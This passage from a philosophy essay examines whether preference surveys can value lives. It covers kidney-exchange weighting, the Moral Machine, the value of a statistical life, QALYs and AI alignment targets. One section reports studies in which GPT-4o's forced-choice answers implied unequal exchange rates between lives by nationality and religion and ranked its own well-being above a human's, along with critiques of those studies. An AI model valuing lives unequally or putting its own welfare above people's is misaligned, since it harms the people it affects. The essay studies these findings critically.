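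Both groups of researchers must assume a common scale before they can talk about an average. Suppose a village trains a chatbot on its residents' ratings to advise on spending a charity fund. One answer recommends meals and another recommends Ben's monument. If the developer gives Ana a utility of 1 for the meals and Ben a utility of 1 for the monument, perfect training, with a distortion of exactly 1, would give their claims equal weight. Scanlon would object that Ana's claim is stronger. To agree with him, the developer would have to give Ben a smaller number, and no further ratings from Ben could justify that change.

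## Kidneys and crashing cars, and surveys about whose life to save

Ana's and Ben's own preferences can't settle whose claim should count for more, but an official could ask other people. Several research teams have surveyed people about decisions in which someone may die. One team used the answers to adjust an algorithm that decides who gets a kidney.

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who would give one but isn't a compatible donor. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. Suppose Ivy has blood type A and her husband has type B. Joe and Karl both have type B, and their wives have type A. Ivy's husband can give a kidney to Joe or Karl, and that man's wife can give one to Ivy. Either way, two patients get a kidney and one man goes without. An algorithm that only counts transplants treats the two swaps as equally good, so details of the software determine which man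 gets a kidney.

### Turning choices between patients into weights

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, 2020) wanted to use people's moral views to choose between patients like Joe and Karl. They asked 100 people, recruited through a website that pays for small tasks, to name four features of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not. Age came up most often, with 80 answers for considering it and 10 against, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Habits that affect health came next, followed by general health. Most participants thought it unacceptable to consider race.

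The researchers gave each of the three popular features two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people saw every pair and chose who should get the kidney.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
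|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 94% | 1 |
| 30, rarely drank, had cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, had cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, had cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drank heavily, had cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

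The scores come from the Bradley–Terry formula, which also turns ratings of chatbot answers into rewards. In the version used here, a patient's chance of winning a comparison is his score divided by the sum of the two scores. The top-ranked patient should therefore beat the next about 81 per cent of the time (1/(1 + 0.236) ≈ 0.81).

As with chatbot answers, the scores reflect how many people prefer one patient to another, not how much stronger they think his claim is. Freedman and colleagues accept that the scores don't mean saving the first patient is more than four times as important as saving the second.

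The researchers used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, considering only medical compatibility. Among the solutions that reach that number, it then picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. So a healthy 30-year-old can take Karl's place, but can't displace two 70-year-olds who drank heavily. The survey never asked people to compare groups of different sizes, so Freedman and colleagues thought it inappropriate to use the scores to choose between them.

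Although the scores were used only to break ties, they greatly changed which patients were matched. In 20 simulations of five years each, the standard algorithm and the new one both matched about 62 per cent of patients. The standard algorithm gave all eight types roughly the same chance, while the new one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

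Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, running from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order. The results hardly changed, because any difference in score is enough to break a tie. A hospital could therefore give all patients almost equal scores and still favor the more popular ones whenever there was a tie. The results depend almost entirely on the order in which the public ranks the patients.

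### The same choice on another day

Some of the same researchers later tested whether people stick to their rankings. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which people chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, which analysed responses from 52 people, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, the elderly relatives they supported, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Six of the pairs were repeated twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled.

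Three of those pairs were easy, and people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. The other three were hard. In one, patient A would gain 10 years of life, supported one elderly relative, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, supported nobody, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese. About 53 per cent of all answers favoured A, and people went against their own usual choice about 14 per cent of the time. They did so 14 and 12 per cent of the time on the other two hard pairs. Only five of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time.

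Carelessness doesn't seem to explain these inconsistent answers. On the pair just described, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. They also changed their answers more often when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients nearly the same priority.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 per cent of possible pairs, and models of different people agreed on about 73 per cent. Some of the disagreement comes from the modelling, since models of an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89 per cent. Even so, it is surprising that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers.

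The samples were small and mostly American, and nobody's answer affected a real patient. In a large survey, many individual changes of mind would cancel out. Such changes matter more for a tool that learns from a single doctor, because her mood on one afternoon could determine decisions for years. If she is indifferent between A and B, her inconsistency is not a fault, but as Boerstler and colleagues point out, A and B still care which of them is chosen. It would be better for the tool to record that she has no preference, so that something other than her mood can break the tie.

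A stable answer may still be a bad one, because people could be consistent about a prejudice. An official who knows that the public won't change its mind still has to ask whether the public is right.

### Forty million crashes

The largest survey of this kind was the Moral Machine, a website showing a self-driving car that could not avoid a fatal crash. Visitors chose which of two outcomes was better. For example, the car might stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians, or swerve into a barrier and kill a child inside. The scenarios varied the number of people and their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Some scenarios offered a choice between saving people and saving pets. The survey also tested whether visitors preferred the car to stay on course.

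*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants also tended to spare women, fit people, people of high status and people who were crossing legally.

Countries fell into what MIT News calls three "clusters" of moral preferences: western, eastern and southern. The preference for the young was weaker in the eastern cluster, which included Japan and Indonesia, than in the other two. In the southern cluster, which included much of Latin America, people had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality also treated rich and poor characters more unequally. The participants were volunteers, not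 a representative sample of any country, so these are better estimates of the views of the website's visitors than of whole nations.

A German government commission had already taken a different approach. Udo di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it, and its members included lawyers, scientists, and representatives of industry and the churches. In June 2017 the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. The government adopted an action plan to implement them two months later, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. One of the rules forbids a car in an unavoidable accident from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

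| Preference on the website | The commission's rules |
|---|---|
| People over animals | Agree |
| More lives over fewer | Allow software designed to reduce the number of injuries in general, but forbid offsetting one victim against another |
| Young over old | Forbid |
| Women over men, fit over unfit | Forbid |

### Choosing between the majority and the rule

A larger or more representative survey couldn't settle this disagreement, because the commission and the majority differ partly over whether majority opinion should decide such things. If Germany held a vote on the rule, the result might be a good reason to keep or repeal it. But voters would first have to decide how to vote, and they couldn't base that decision on the result.

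People can correct their own preferences to some extent. Freedman and colleagues note that people often show racial and gender biases that they reject as improper. Because the researchers first asked which features should count, race never entered their data. But their participants wanted age to count, by 80 answers to 10. A designer who used the same procedure for cars would exclude race but include age, and the commission would object to using age.

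The case for sparing the young rests on reasons other than its popularity. A child usually has more years to lose and has had less of her life so far. Everyone who is old was once young, so a policy of sparing the young could benefit a person at one age and count against her at another. None of this implies that an old man's life is worth less than a child's. Visitors to the Moral Machine also tended to spare executives over homeless people, and it is hard to think of a comparable justification. The data contain both preferences in the same form. The first is respectable and the second ugly because of the reasons available for each, and more votes wouldn't change those reasons.

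The commission can give reasons too. A state that required cars to take age into account would rank its citizens by a feature they can't change. German law is especially strict about sacrificing some people to save others. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, holding that it treated the innocent passengers as mere objects. A car's sensors may also mistake a short adult for a child.

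Someone could reasonably accept the commission's rule for cars and still let age break ties between kidney patients. A kidney exchange gives a benefit, which a younger patient may have longer to enjoy, while a car that swerves towards an old man kills him. The first kidney survey can't show whether its participants reasoned this way. Someone who chose the 30-year-old might have been thinking about years of life or about fairness, or might have felt that old people matter less. Boerstler and colleagues listed expected years of life separately, which removes some of the confusion but doesn't show why participants cared about them.

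### Whether opinions can set the worth of a life

Suppose a popular film about a heroic alcoholic makes the public more sympathetic to heavy drinkers. A hospital then repeats the kidney survey, and the score of a 70-year-old who drank heavily rises from 0.011 to 0.05. People's opinion of him has changed, but nobody would say that his life has become more valuable. Either the old opinion or the new one could be wrong.

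Such an opinion can rest on a factual mistake. A participant might think a patient had destroyed his kidneys by drinking when the patient had inherited the disease. An informed-preference theory would correct this mistake, but it would not correct someone who knew the facts and thought drinkers deserved to suffer. An opinion can also be unjust without any factual mistake, as when most people in a town think the lives of a religious minority count for less. If the scores made it true that some lives were worth more, the minority could never accuse the majority of getting the scores wrong.

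These surveys also differ from a patient's choice of her own treatment because respondents are choosing what other people get. Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that utilitarians should not count such "external" preferences, because counting them makes a person's share depend on how much others respect or like her. An aid agency could exclude external preferences and still have plenty left to count, but the kidney survey collected only external ones. If the exchange instead consulted the patients' preferences about their own lives, Joe and Karl would each want the kidney, and the exchange would have no basis in those preferences for giving one more weight than the other.

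Officials can answer that they have to choose somehow. An exchange already uses weights, and Freedman and colleagues say committees often set them in opaque and ad hoc ways. Without weights, the choice between Joe and Karl would depend on arbitrary details of the software. Philosophers haven't agreed on a theory that could replace the committee, and the surveys at least make the considerations explicit. People are also more likely to donate organs to a system they think is fair.

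This is a good argument for consulting the public, and most of the researchers claim no more than that. Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and doctors. They take no position on whether the effects in their simulations count for or against giving some patients priority. Awad and colleagues deny that governments must follow the public's wish to spare children, but they warn that officials who reject it will have to explain their decision and should expect anger the first time a car sacrifices a child.

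Legitimacy gives officials a right to act on a decision, but doesn't guarantee that the decision is just. A parliament can pass an unjust law by a fair procedure. An online survey also may not confer much legitimacy. The 289 participants earned a dollar each, spent seven minutes on average, and weren't accountable to anyone. A citizens' jury that heard from patients and doctors, and published its reasons, would have more legitimacy. Officials could also toss a coin between Joe and Karl. They would still have to decide that an equal chance is fairer than a ranking, but they would not have to say whose life is worth more.

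### Exchange rates in a language model

A language model can also answer questions about whose life to save. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers fit a utility function. They gave models pairs of outcomes, asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and allowed only the replies "A" and "B". They asked about each pair many times, with the outcomes in both orders.

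They then fitted a formula in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average, μ, with a spread, σ:

P(x beats y) = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability, so a gap of zero gives 50 per cent. Larger models' choices fitted such utilities better, and fewer of their preferences ran in circles. To compare lives, the researchers asked about different numbers of people from each country and fitted a curve for each country:

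utility of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b

The number a measures how much the size of the group matters, and b measures how the model rates one life from that country. The exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which two curves give the same utility. If Japan and the United States have the same a, one Japanese life equals this many American lives:

exp((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a)

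For GPT-4o the answer was about ten. The same method equated one atheist's life with about ten Christian lives, and rated the model's own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* used a similar method to measure how newer models value people of different races and sexes. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast treated the groups roughly equally. This suggests the pattern wasn't peculiar to GPT-4o, but a second test with a similar method will share any faults in the first.

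One difficulty is that a ratio of ten can come from a strong bias or a slight one. Suppose each σ² is 0.5:

| a | Gap in b | One Japanese life chosen over one American life | American lives equal to one Japanese life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 99% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 59% | 10 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 59% | 1.3 |

The model in the middle row barely prefers the Japanese life, but the number of people hardly affects its answers either, so it takes ten American lives to make up for a small difference. Ignoring numbers this way is also a serious fault in anything that allocates medicine, but it is a different fault from despising Americans, and you can't tell from the ratio alone which one a model has.

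Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the wording mattered by translating the questions into six other languages, changing the phrasing and labels, and putting the questions after long passages of computer code. The utilities stayed highly correlated. But the outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and a correlation across such different outcomes can stay high even if similar ones, such as saving people from different countries, change order.

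Other tests found that how models valued lives depended heavily on the wording of the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) got results like the original when GPT-4o had to choose one of the options. With a neutral option added, it consistently valued lives from all the countries equally. Critics also pointed out that the original question asks which state of the world is preferable, not whom to save, and that a model might treat an option as news about a country. When they reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. One of the original researchers replied that the rewording may describe different situations, but reported that letting a model reason before it answers also brings the rates much closer to one. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences between countries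 shift with the setting in which people use the models.

Mazeika and colleagues answer the result with the neutral option by noting that a model may deny favouring any nationality when asked directly, so "neutral" could be a polite reply that hides a real leaning. They also argue that a model with no preference tends to pick the same letter every time, and that asking in both orders cancels this out. They are right that a forced choice can reveal something a polite answer conceals. But if changing the question or letting the model reason briefly removes most of the difference, the exchange rate describes how the model answers one kind of question, not a fixed value it places on lives. To find out whether the bias matters in practice, researchers would need to watch models do work such as sorting requests for medical aid, with the instructions and options they would really have.

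### If a model matched people exactly

Mazeika and colleagues suggest replacing a model's utilities with those of a citizens' assembly. In a first test, they trained a small model on the votes of a simulated assembly, in which another language model played six Americans for each question, with profiles based on census data. The trained model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6 per cent of new questions, up from 73.2 per cent. This shows that training can change such answers, but because no real Americans voted, it doesn't show that the answers now match what Americans think.

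Suppose a later version did match real people perfectly, and gave the same exchange rates between lives as a careful survey of the whole population. Officials could use the model to predict which policies would cause outrage, and nobody could accuse the company of substituting its own ranking for the public's. If the model also reproduced people's changes of mind, a hospital could even use it to tell when a case was close.

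The company would still have to choose whose preferences to match. A model that matched the eastern cluster of the Moral Machine would give less priority to children than one that matched the southern cluster. If people in every country slightly favoured their compatriots, a model that adapted to each user would rate the same Nigerian's life higher for a user in Lagos than for one in Boston. Averaging preferences over the world would remove this difference but favour the largest countries, unless somebody decided to weight them differently.

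Even if the model's rates matched the public's perfectly, that would not make it right to act on them. GPT-4o's ratio of ten to one shocked people because they think a Japanese life and an American life matter equally, and hardly anyone waited for a survey before objecting. If a survey then found that the public also valued one Japanese life at ten American lives, the model would be perfectly aligned with the public's preferences, but an American patient would have the same complaint against the public as against the model.

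## Paying for a lower risk of death, and the value of a life

The surveys about kidneys and crashing cars asked people which strangers to save. A government deciding whether to clean up a river usually starts instead from how much people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, so no one's claim to protection depends on how much others like her. The answers affect many decisions. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, notes that the largest benefits of major US federal regulations come from rules that reduce the risk of death.

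Suppose 100,000 people drink from a river below a chemical works, and a filter would cut each person's risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. On average the filter would prevent one death, though nobody could say whose. If each person would pay $100 for it, together they would pay:

100,000 × $100 = $10 million for one death averted

Economists call this the value of a statistical life. The town should buy the filter if it costs $7 million, but spend the money on something else if it costs $12 million.

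Towns rarely collect money this way, so economists infer the payments from other choices. If window cleaners on tall buildings earn $1,000 a year more than those who clean bungalows, and face an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of dying each year, their extra pay also implies $10 million per death. Other researchers ask people in surveys. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has risen with prices and real incomes.

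Using one figure for every project helps governments notice waste. *Murdering Statistical Lives...?* (Linnerooth, 1982) cites a 1963 calculation that the US Air Force was spending $9 million to prevent a death with an ejection capsule for its B-58 bomber, when as little as $1,099 could prevent one on the roads. An agency that refuses to set a price and leaves deaths out of its sums treats them as costing nothing. An opinion piece in Fortune, *The EPA just valued a human life at $0*, accuses the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of doing this with air-pollution rules.

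### If people knew who would die

John Broome thinks this way of pricing death takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. *Trying to value a life* (Broome 1978) starts from the test that economists used to justify adding up payments. They ask each person who would lose by a project for the smallest sum that would compensate her, and each person who would gain for the most she would pay. If the gainers would pay more in total than the losers require, they can compensate the losers and nobody ends up worse off.

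Suppose the project is a tunnel, and digging it will kill one worker. If we set aside what he could leave to his family, no sum could compensate him, because he couldn't spend it. By this test his death has an infinite cost, so the tunnel fails even if it would spare millions of people great suffering. Broome thought this result was plainly wrong. The economist E. J. Mishan had tried to avoid it by compensating people for the risk of death instead. If 1,000 workers each face a 1 in 1,000 risk, each will accept a finite sum, so the total is finite too.

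Broome objected that a particular worker is still going to die, and that he accepts the money only because he doesn't know he is the one. Several of Broome's cases make the same point:

- A computer has put the victims' names in a sealed box. Opening it would make the project fail the test, so the government leaves it shut and goes ahead.
- A government plans to close the only clinic for a rare, fatal disease. It knows from laboratory tests who has the disease but hasn't told them, so it can compensate them cheaply for what they think is a small risk.
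- One project would kill a person whose name everyone knows, while another would kill 1,000 people whose names nobody knows. Mishan's method favours killing the thousand.
- People may ignore a risk of 1 in 10 million and ask for nothing. A country of 50 million could then kill five people at random and record no cost.

Broome concluded that money is a poor measure of death, not that a life is infinitely valuable. He compared money to roses, pointing out that no number of roses could compensate people for a major loss, which shows only that roses are a poor measure of such losses. He thought the compensation test therefore can't judge any project that will kill someone.

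Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, show that the problem arises even when nobody is certain to die. A simplified version of their model uses round numbers. Suppose staying alive is worth $10 million to a worker, and extra money is worth its face value to her if she lives and nothing if she dies. If x is her risk of dying, the smallest compensation she will accept, C, in millions of dollars, satisfies:

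(1 − x) × (10 + C) = 10, so C = 10x / (1 − x)

| Risk of death | Compensation she needs | Compensation divided by risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $10 million |
| 1 in 4 | $3.3 million | $13.3 million |
| 1 in 2 | $10 million | $20 million |
| 99 in 100 | $990 million | $1 billion |
| Certain | No sum is enough | – |

When the risk of death is small, the price a person puts on each unit of risk hardly changes as the risk grows. At higher risks the price rises steeply, because she is less likely to live to spend the money.

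Suppose a project would pay Hannah and Luke $4 million each and expose them to an average risk of death of 1 in 4. If that is all they know, each needs $3.3 million in compensation. The total of $6.7 million is less than the $8 million they would gain, so the project passes. Then a medical test shows that Hannah's risk is 1 in 2 and Luke's is zero. Hannah alone now needs $10 million, so the project fails. Yet the expected number of deaths is still 0.5, and their average expected utility is still 10.5, compared with 10 if the project doesn't go ahead. The total compensation changed only because they learned who was in danger, not because either of them now values money or survival differently.

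### Consent, and pricing risk instead of lives

In *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector*, Usher (1985) sides with the economists James Buchanan and Roger Faith, who answered Broome by appealing to consent. They held that the only test of whether one project is better for everyone than another is whether everyone affected agrees to it. On this view, a tunnel worker who accepts extra pay for a known risk has no complaint if the roof falls on him, because nobody cheated him and he was only unlucky. People make a similar trade whenever they drive to a cheaper supermarket.

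The reply succeeds for workers who know as much as anyone does, receive the money and are free to refuse. It fails for the patients at the clinic, because their government is hiding what they would most want to know. It also doesn't cover most of what governments do with these figures. Linnerooth points out that economists' usual rule requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, not that they do. If the town rejects the $12 million filter, the families by the river are paid nothing, and some of them may have voted for the filter. They would have accepted $100 to go without it, but that doesn't mean they agreed to go without it for nothing.

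Consent under risk is also a problem for anyone who relies on informed preferences, because the most important fact about a deadly project is whether it will kill you. A fully informed victim would turn down every offer, so the method gives a finite price only when people lack information that the theory requires them to have. A preferentist can reasonably limit the requirement to information that somebody could find in time. But then he has to say whether officials must open the sealed box, or wait a day for the test results, and he can't work that out from people's payments for risk.

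Officials often answer differently. EPA says it estimates what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, and does not put a dollar value on individual lives. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) adds that the agency's policies only make an early death slightly less likely for any given person, and don't guarantee that the person will avoid one.

Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, rejects this distinction. A risk of death is bad because death is bad, and according to expected utility theory a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is 1/10,000 as bad as death. Anyone who prices the risk has therefore implied a price for the death. EPA analysts add up the small risks across a population to get a number of lives saved, so it is hard for them to maintain that they are not valuing lives.

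Still, the officials are right that the figure is a rate for small risks. It doesn't measure what someone would pay to escape near-certain death. Linnerooth took a similar middle position, that pricing deaths in advance is legitimate when the risks are small but not when they are large. On her view, the town can use the $10 million figure to compare a filter with a crash barrier, since both reduce small risks to many people, but not to decide whether to spend $11 million on rescuing a trapped miner.

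Payments for risk can also support a fair policy for a bad reason. Broome agrees with Diamond that it is fairer to spread a risk over 10,000 people than to impose certain death on one. In 1982 Britain's National Radiological Protection Board used compensation figures to conclude that it was much better to spread a given number of radiation deaths across the country than to concentrate them near a nuclear plant. Spreading them might also be fairer. But the board's figures led to that conclusion only because money is less useful to people who will probably die, which has nothing to do with fairness.

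Income also affects how much people would pay. If a banker would pay $300 for the filter and a cleaner would pay $30, their answers imply $30 million for his life and $3 million for hers. According to Broome, money matters more to the cleaner, so the gap doesn't show that she values her life less. The Department of Transportation uses a single figure for everyone, which avoids ranking the banker above the cleaner, but this equality doesn't come from their preferences. Broome's *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* criticizes an EPA estimate of the damage from climate change that valued lives by willingness to pay without adjusting for how much money means to different people. Such a calculation gives less weight to saving people in poor countries.

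### Counting years of health

Putting the same price on every death also treats saving a baby the same as giving a dying man three more weeks. Broome thinks agencies should at least count the years of life they save. Health economists already do this, and they also adjust each year for the person's health. Their unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in poorer health counts as less, and being dead counts as 0.

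The scores come partly from the time trade-off. A researcher asks someone to imagine living for ten years with a condition, then asks how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is eight, the condition scores 8/10, or 0.8. *Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration* also describes the standard gamble, which works like the gambles used to measure the sick woman's utilities, with immediate death as the worst outcome.

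With these scores, a health service can compare very different treatments. A drug that gives a man five more years at 0.8 produces 5 × 0.8 = 4 QALYs. A hip operation that raises a woman's score from 0.6 to 0.8 for 20 years also produces 20 × 0.2 = 4 QALYs, although it doesn't lengthen her life.

### Whether to ask patients or the public

The score for a condition depends on who gives it. *Utility Values for Advanced Soft Tissue Sarcoma Health States* asked members of the British public to imagine a worsening cancer, and their average time trade-off score was 0.30. Patients with the same type of cancer at that stage had scored 0.56 in an earlier trial.

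The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The trial recruited only patients who had responded well to chemotherapy, and it used a questionnaire, the EQ-5D, in which patients describe their own health. The weights that turn those descriptions into a score normally come from a survey of the general public (*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*). The gap of 0.26 may therefore reflect people imagining the disease as worse than patients find it, rather than patients minding the same symptoms less. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that measurement methods explain most gaps of this kind.

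That suspicion has some support. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* cites a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical scores to conditions that both groups had to imagine. Under the time trade-off method, however, patients gave lower scores. When patients rated their own health and the public imagined it, patients gave higher scores. The patients may have adapted to their illness, which healthy people tend not to consider when they imagine being ill. But some of this adaptation may be closer to Jayamma's acceptance of low pay than to a real gain.

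Whichever group is right, the choice between them can decide who gets treated:

| One year of | QALYs by the patients' score (0.56) | QALYs by the public's score (0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra life with the cancer | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Full health in place of the cancer | 0.44 | 0.70 |

Suppose a drug costs £15,000 and gives a patient one more year with the cancer. It costs about £27,000 per QALY by the patients' score and £50,000 by the public's. A health service that paid up to £30,000 per QALY would buy the drug only if it used the patients' score. But that score also makes a cure look less valuable, so using it doesn't always benefit patients.

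Countries disagree about whose preferences to use. According to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, the British and Dutch agencies recommend using the public's preferences, while Sweden's agency for dental and pharmaceutical benefits prefers those of patients. One reason to ask the public is that it pays for the care, and one reason to ask patients is that they know what the illness is like. *Whom should we ask?* found 82 articles with arguments on the question, and sorted the arguments into 16 themes in favour of patients and 19 in favour of the public.

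A poll couldn't settle this, because somebody would first have to decide whether patients' votes should count for more. Even one person's preferences may not be enough. A woman might give the cancer 0.30 while she is healthy and 0.56 after she has lived with it for a year. To judge her whole life, she has to combine the two answers. Broome argues that when people's preferences change over a lifetime, those preferences can't determine how to combine them. An official could reasonably trust her later answer because she knows more, or her earlier one because she hadn't yet lowered her hopes. Either way, he would be relying on a view about what makes a judgement trustworthy.

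### A shorter score for a disabled life

Suppose Fay and Gwen will both die without a transplant, and either would live for 20 years with one. Fay uses a wheelchair, and people surveyed rate her condition at 0.8. Treating her would produce 16 QALYs and treating Gwen would produce 20, so a hospital that maximised QALYs would save Gwen. Fay can object that her 20 years are all she has, and that the hospital is letting her die because she is disabled.

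Defenders of QALYs reply that care is limited, and that spending money where it does less good leaves other patients in worse health. This is a strong reply when a health service is choosing between treatments. A service that ignored quality of life would have no reason to fund the hip operation. The philosopher Paul Menzel takes the argument further in *Strong Medicine*. According to course notes from Pomona College, he uses such surveys as evidence of what people would consent to go without, even if it might benefit them. A healthy person might well accept a rule that gives her better care overall but a slightly worse chance of a transplant if she later becomes disabled. But if Fay was born with her condition, she never had the healthy person's prospects, so it is much less clear that she would have agreed.

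Broome discusses patients who have other health problems. He accepts that treating an otherwise healthy person does more good, but thinks it is unfair to deny people life-saving treatment because their lives are already less good than they might be. He would leave the estimate of benefit alone and weigh fairness separately. That seems right, though defenders of Fay may also dispute the estimate. If wheelchair users rated their own condition at 0.95, treating Fay would produce 19 QALYs. The estimate would still favor Gwen, and each year of a treatment that restored Fay's ability to walk would count for 0.05 QALYs instead of 0.2.

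A hospital could instead count every added year as a full year for everyone. Fay and Gwen would then tie at 20. But a drug that gave Fay 20 years in a wheelchair would also tie with one that gave her 20 years and let her walk, even if she badly wanted to walk. It makes more sense to use the scores to choose between treatments for Fay, but not to choose between Fay and Gwen. Gwen has no stronger claim to stay alive than Fay, and a more accurate score for life in a wheelchair wouldn't change that.

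### Hausman on the value of health

In *Valuing health*, Hausman criticises existing health measurement systems for assuming without argument that they should value conditions by preferences or well-being, a case he developed in a 2015 book of the same name. Most people who answer the surveys used in these systems have never had the conditions they are rating, and have little time to think about each one. Like the gamblers whose prices for bets contradicted their choices between them, they may have to form a view on the spot. Their answers are useful only if they judge the conditions well, and someone who had studied a condition carefully should judge it better. Hausman would therefore have health analysts evaluate conditions directly instead of polling people.

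Hausman also distinguishes private from public values of health. A private value depends on the activities and goals a person has already chosen. For example, numb fingertips would be a disaster for a violinist and a nuisance for a runner. A public value depends on the whole range of important activities, including those the person hasn't chosen, because a government should care about giving people a wide choice of lives as well as helping them succeed in the ones they choose. He thinks public values should guide spending on health.

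This accounts for adaptation better than either kind of survey does. A climber who loses the use of her legs might take up chess and honestly rate her life as highly as before. A government can believe her and still have a good reason to fund research into spinal injuries, since being able to walk makes many other activities possible.

A preferentist can fairly ask who decides which activities are important. Officials who have never used a wheelchair may exaggerate how much using one limits people, so they would need to ask people like Fay. Hausman can accept her answers as evidence about the condition without treating them as the measure of its value. Her objection still applies to his approach, because a condition that prevents many activities gets a lower score, and a hospital that multiplied her 20 years by that score would choose Gwen. But the score would measure how much the condition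 restricts what people can do, and that restriction is a poor reason to think Fay has less to lose by dying.

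## Written standards for AI assistants as an alternative to preferences

Hausman wants analysts to judge health conditions by a public standard instead of polling people about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose something similar for AI. They think a system should meet a normative standard that fits its job, and that the people it affects should agree on that standard. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a chatbot should avoid harmful language.

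This leaves plenty of room for preferences. A travel program can reasonably learn how a customer weighs comfort against price and pick the flight that scores highest, because people are usually willing to make that trade-off and little else depends on it. A general assistant also has to learn what each user wants, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish this from learning how to help the user given those wants. An accountant who learns that a client would like to pay no tax still needs to know which deductions are legal. Raters who judge answers by a company's instructions already apply a written standard, so the proposal would mostly change who chooses the standard and how openly.

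### An assistant for someone who can't choose

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should decide what makes a good assistant, but they suggest four features:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what a person prefers, or that her preferences in one setting carry over to another.
- It recognises that some choices are hard, and doesn't pretend to know which option is better.
- It respects the values behind her requests, and lets them change without manipulating them.
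- It respects other people too, so it might try to calm someone who wants revenge, and might refuse to help him take it.

Suppose the woman who can't choose between nursing and carpentry asks such an assistant what to do. A good assistant would look for facts she couldn't learn in a month at each job, such as how many nurses leave within five years and what carpentry does to people's knees. It wouldn't break the deadlock by giving each career a number. If she has missed something decisive, for instance that the nursing college is about to close, it should say so at once. If nothing settles the matter, it should tell her that and leave the choice to her.

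This seems right, but it is harder to say what the assistant should do if she replies that she's exhausted and just wants it to pick. Refusing would protect her freedom to choose but ignore her request. It could offer to toss a coin, which would give her a decision without pretending there was a reason for it. Even then, it would have influenced her by deciding which facts to mention and whether to start with the pay or the knees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant should let values change only in "normatively acceptable" ways, but they admit it isn't obvious which ways are acceptable. So designers can't use their ideal to distinguish the opera lessons from the stream of clips.

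A preferentist may answer that written standards merely describe the assistant most people would prefer. That is probably true for this woman, and both approaches could lead to the same advice. They differ when a user would rather have an assistant that flatters him or helps him get revenge.

### Gabriel's six targets

The proposal narrows an earlier one by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind. His *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) compares six things a system could align with. The table applies them to the case of a man with a gambling problem who tells his AI assistant to move this month's rent into his betting account.

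| Target | What the assistant might do | Gabriel's worry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Move the rent | It may be too literal, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold |
| Expressed intentions | Check that he means the rent, then move it | People can intend things that are irrational, misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Move it every month without asking, because he always has | People choose things that harm them, want to control others, and adapt to deprivation |
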